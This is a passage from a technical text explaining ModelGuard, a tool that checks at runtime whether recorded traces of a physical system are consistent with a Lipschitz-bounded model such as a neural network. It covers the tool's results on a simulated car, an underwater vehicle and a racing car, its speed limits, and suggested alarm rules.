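Such changes make it useful to keep comparing a model with the real system while it runs. *ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) does this for any model with a known Lipschitz constant, including neural networks. It checks whether any admissible *parameters* (unknown quantities such as the starting position) would let the model reproduce a recorded trace to within an allowed error. If so, the trace is *consistent* with the model.

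The tool tries random parameters one after another. If a choice reproduces the trace, the search is over and the label "consistent" is certain. If a choice misses, the Lipschitz constant L rules out its neighbours as well, because the model's output cannot change fast enough to close the gap. In every parameter, the ruled-out region extends a distance of

(mismatch − allowed error)/L

in each direction. For example, one of the test models has L = 3.47 and an allowed error of 0.005. A sample that misses by 0.352 rules out everything within 0.1 of it.

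If no sample succeeds, the tool labels the trace inconsistent and reports a confidence, which is the share of the parameter space it has ruled out. A confidence of 90% means that at least 90% of the space contains no explanation for the trace, but the rest still might. It is not the probability that the trace is inconsistent. Computing the exact share is slow because the ruled-out regions overlap, so the tool calculates a lower bound that holds with a probability the user chooses.

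Carpenter and colleagues tested three neural networks:

| System | Traces | Labelled consistent | Average confidence for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car on a steep hill | 40, half with added noise | 20 | Above 90% |
| Simulated underwater vehicle | 36, half with a damaged fin | 21 | Above 80% |
| Small real racing car with a laser scanner | 88 | 55 | About 60% |

The underwater vehicle results show that the method can miss faults. Only 18 of the traces came from the undamaged vehicle, so at least three of the 21 consistent traces came from the damaged one. Those traces were correctly labeled consistent, because some choice of parameters did reproduce them, but the monitor missed the damage. Allowing a model's parameters to vary more widely lets it reproduce the effects of more faults, which the monitor can then miss.

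Speed is the other limit. The tool confirmed consistent traces in less than half a second, but reaching high confidence in an inconsistent label took too long for use during operation. For example, the racing car's network has three parameters, L is 64, and its outputs lie between −1 and 1. Even if every sample missed by the largest possible amount, each would rule out a cube only 0.056 wide, and covering the parameter space would take at least 260,000 samples. At the measured 10.6 microseconds per sample, that is almost three seconds. Real mismatches are smaller, so the check would need more samples and take longer.

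Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest raising an alarm when the tool has failed to confirm consistency for some time, without waiting for high confidence. They looked at four runs of the racing car, two of which crashed. An alarm that sounded when more than two thirds of the last second was inconsistent would have given three seconds' warning. This result is encouraging, but four runs are too few to estimate how often such an alarm would be false. The network predicted the scanner's readings from the car's position and heading, without control inputs, so the test checked a model of the sensor, not of the car's motion.

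Other monitors check slightly different things. The 2020 method for invalidating unknown Lipschitz systems, discussed earlier, can show that a model does not fit a trace but, according to Carpenter and colleagues, cannot label the model consistent. The trajectory check by Prajapat and colleagues, also described earlier, is fast because it needs no search, but it detects an error only after the gap between the planned and actual trajectories exceeds its bound.

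When the simulator M is too slow to run thousands of times a second, a proof of conformance lets the monitor run the fast network f instead and still draw conclusions about M. Suppose f stays within ε of M over the whole trace for all admissible parameters. If no admissible parameters let f reproduce a recording to within m + ε, then none let M reproduce it to within m.

An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act. A racing car can brake in three seconds, but an insulin pump cannot take back doses it has already given, so a monitor for an artificial pancreas has to detect a mismatch well before glucose becomes low.
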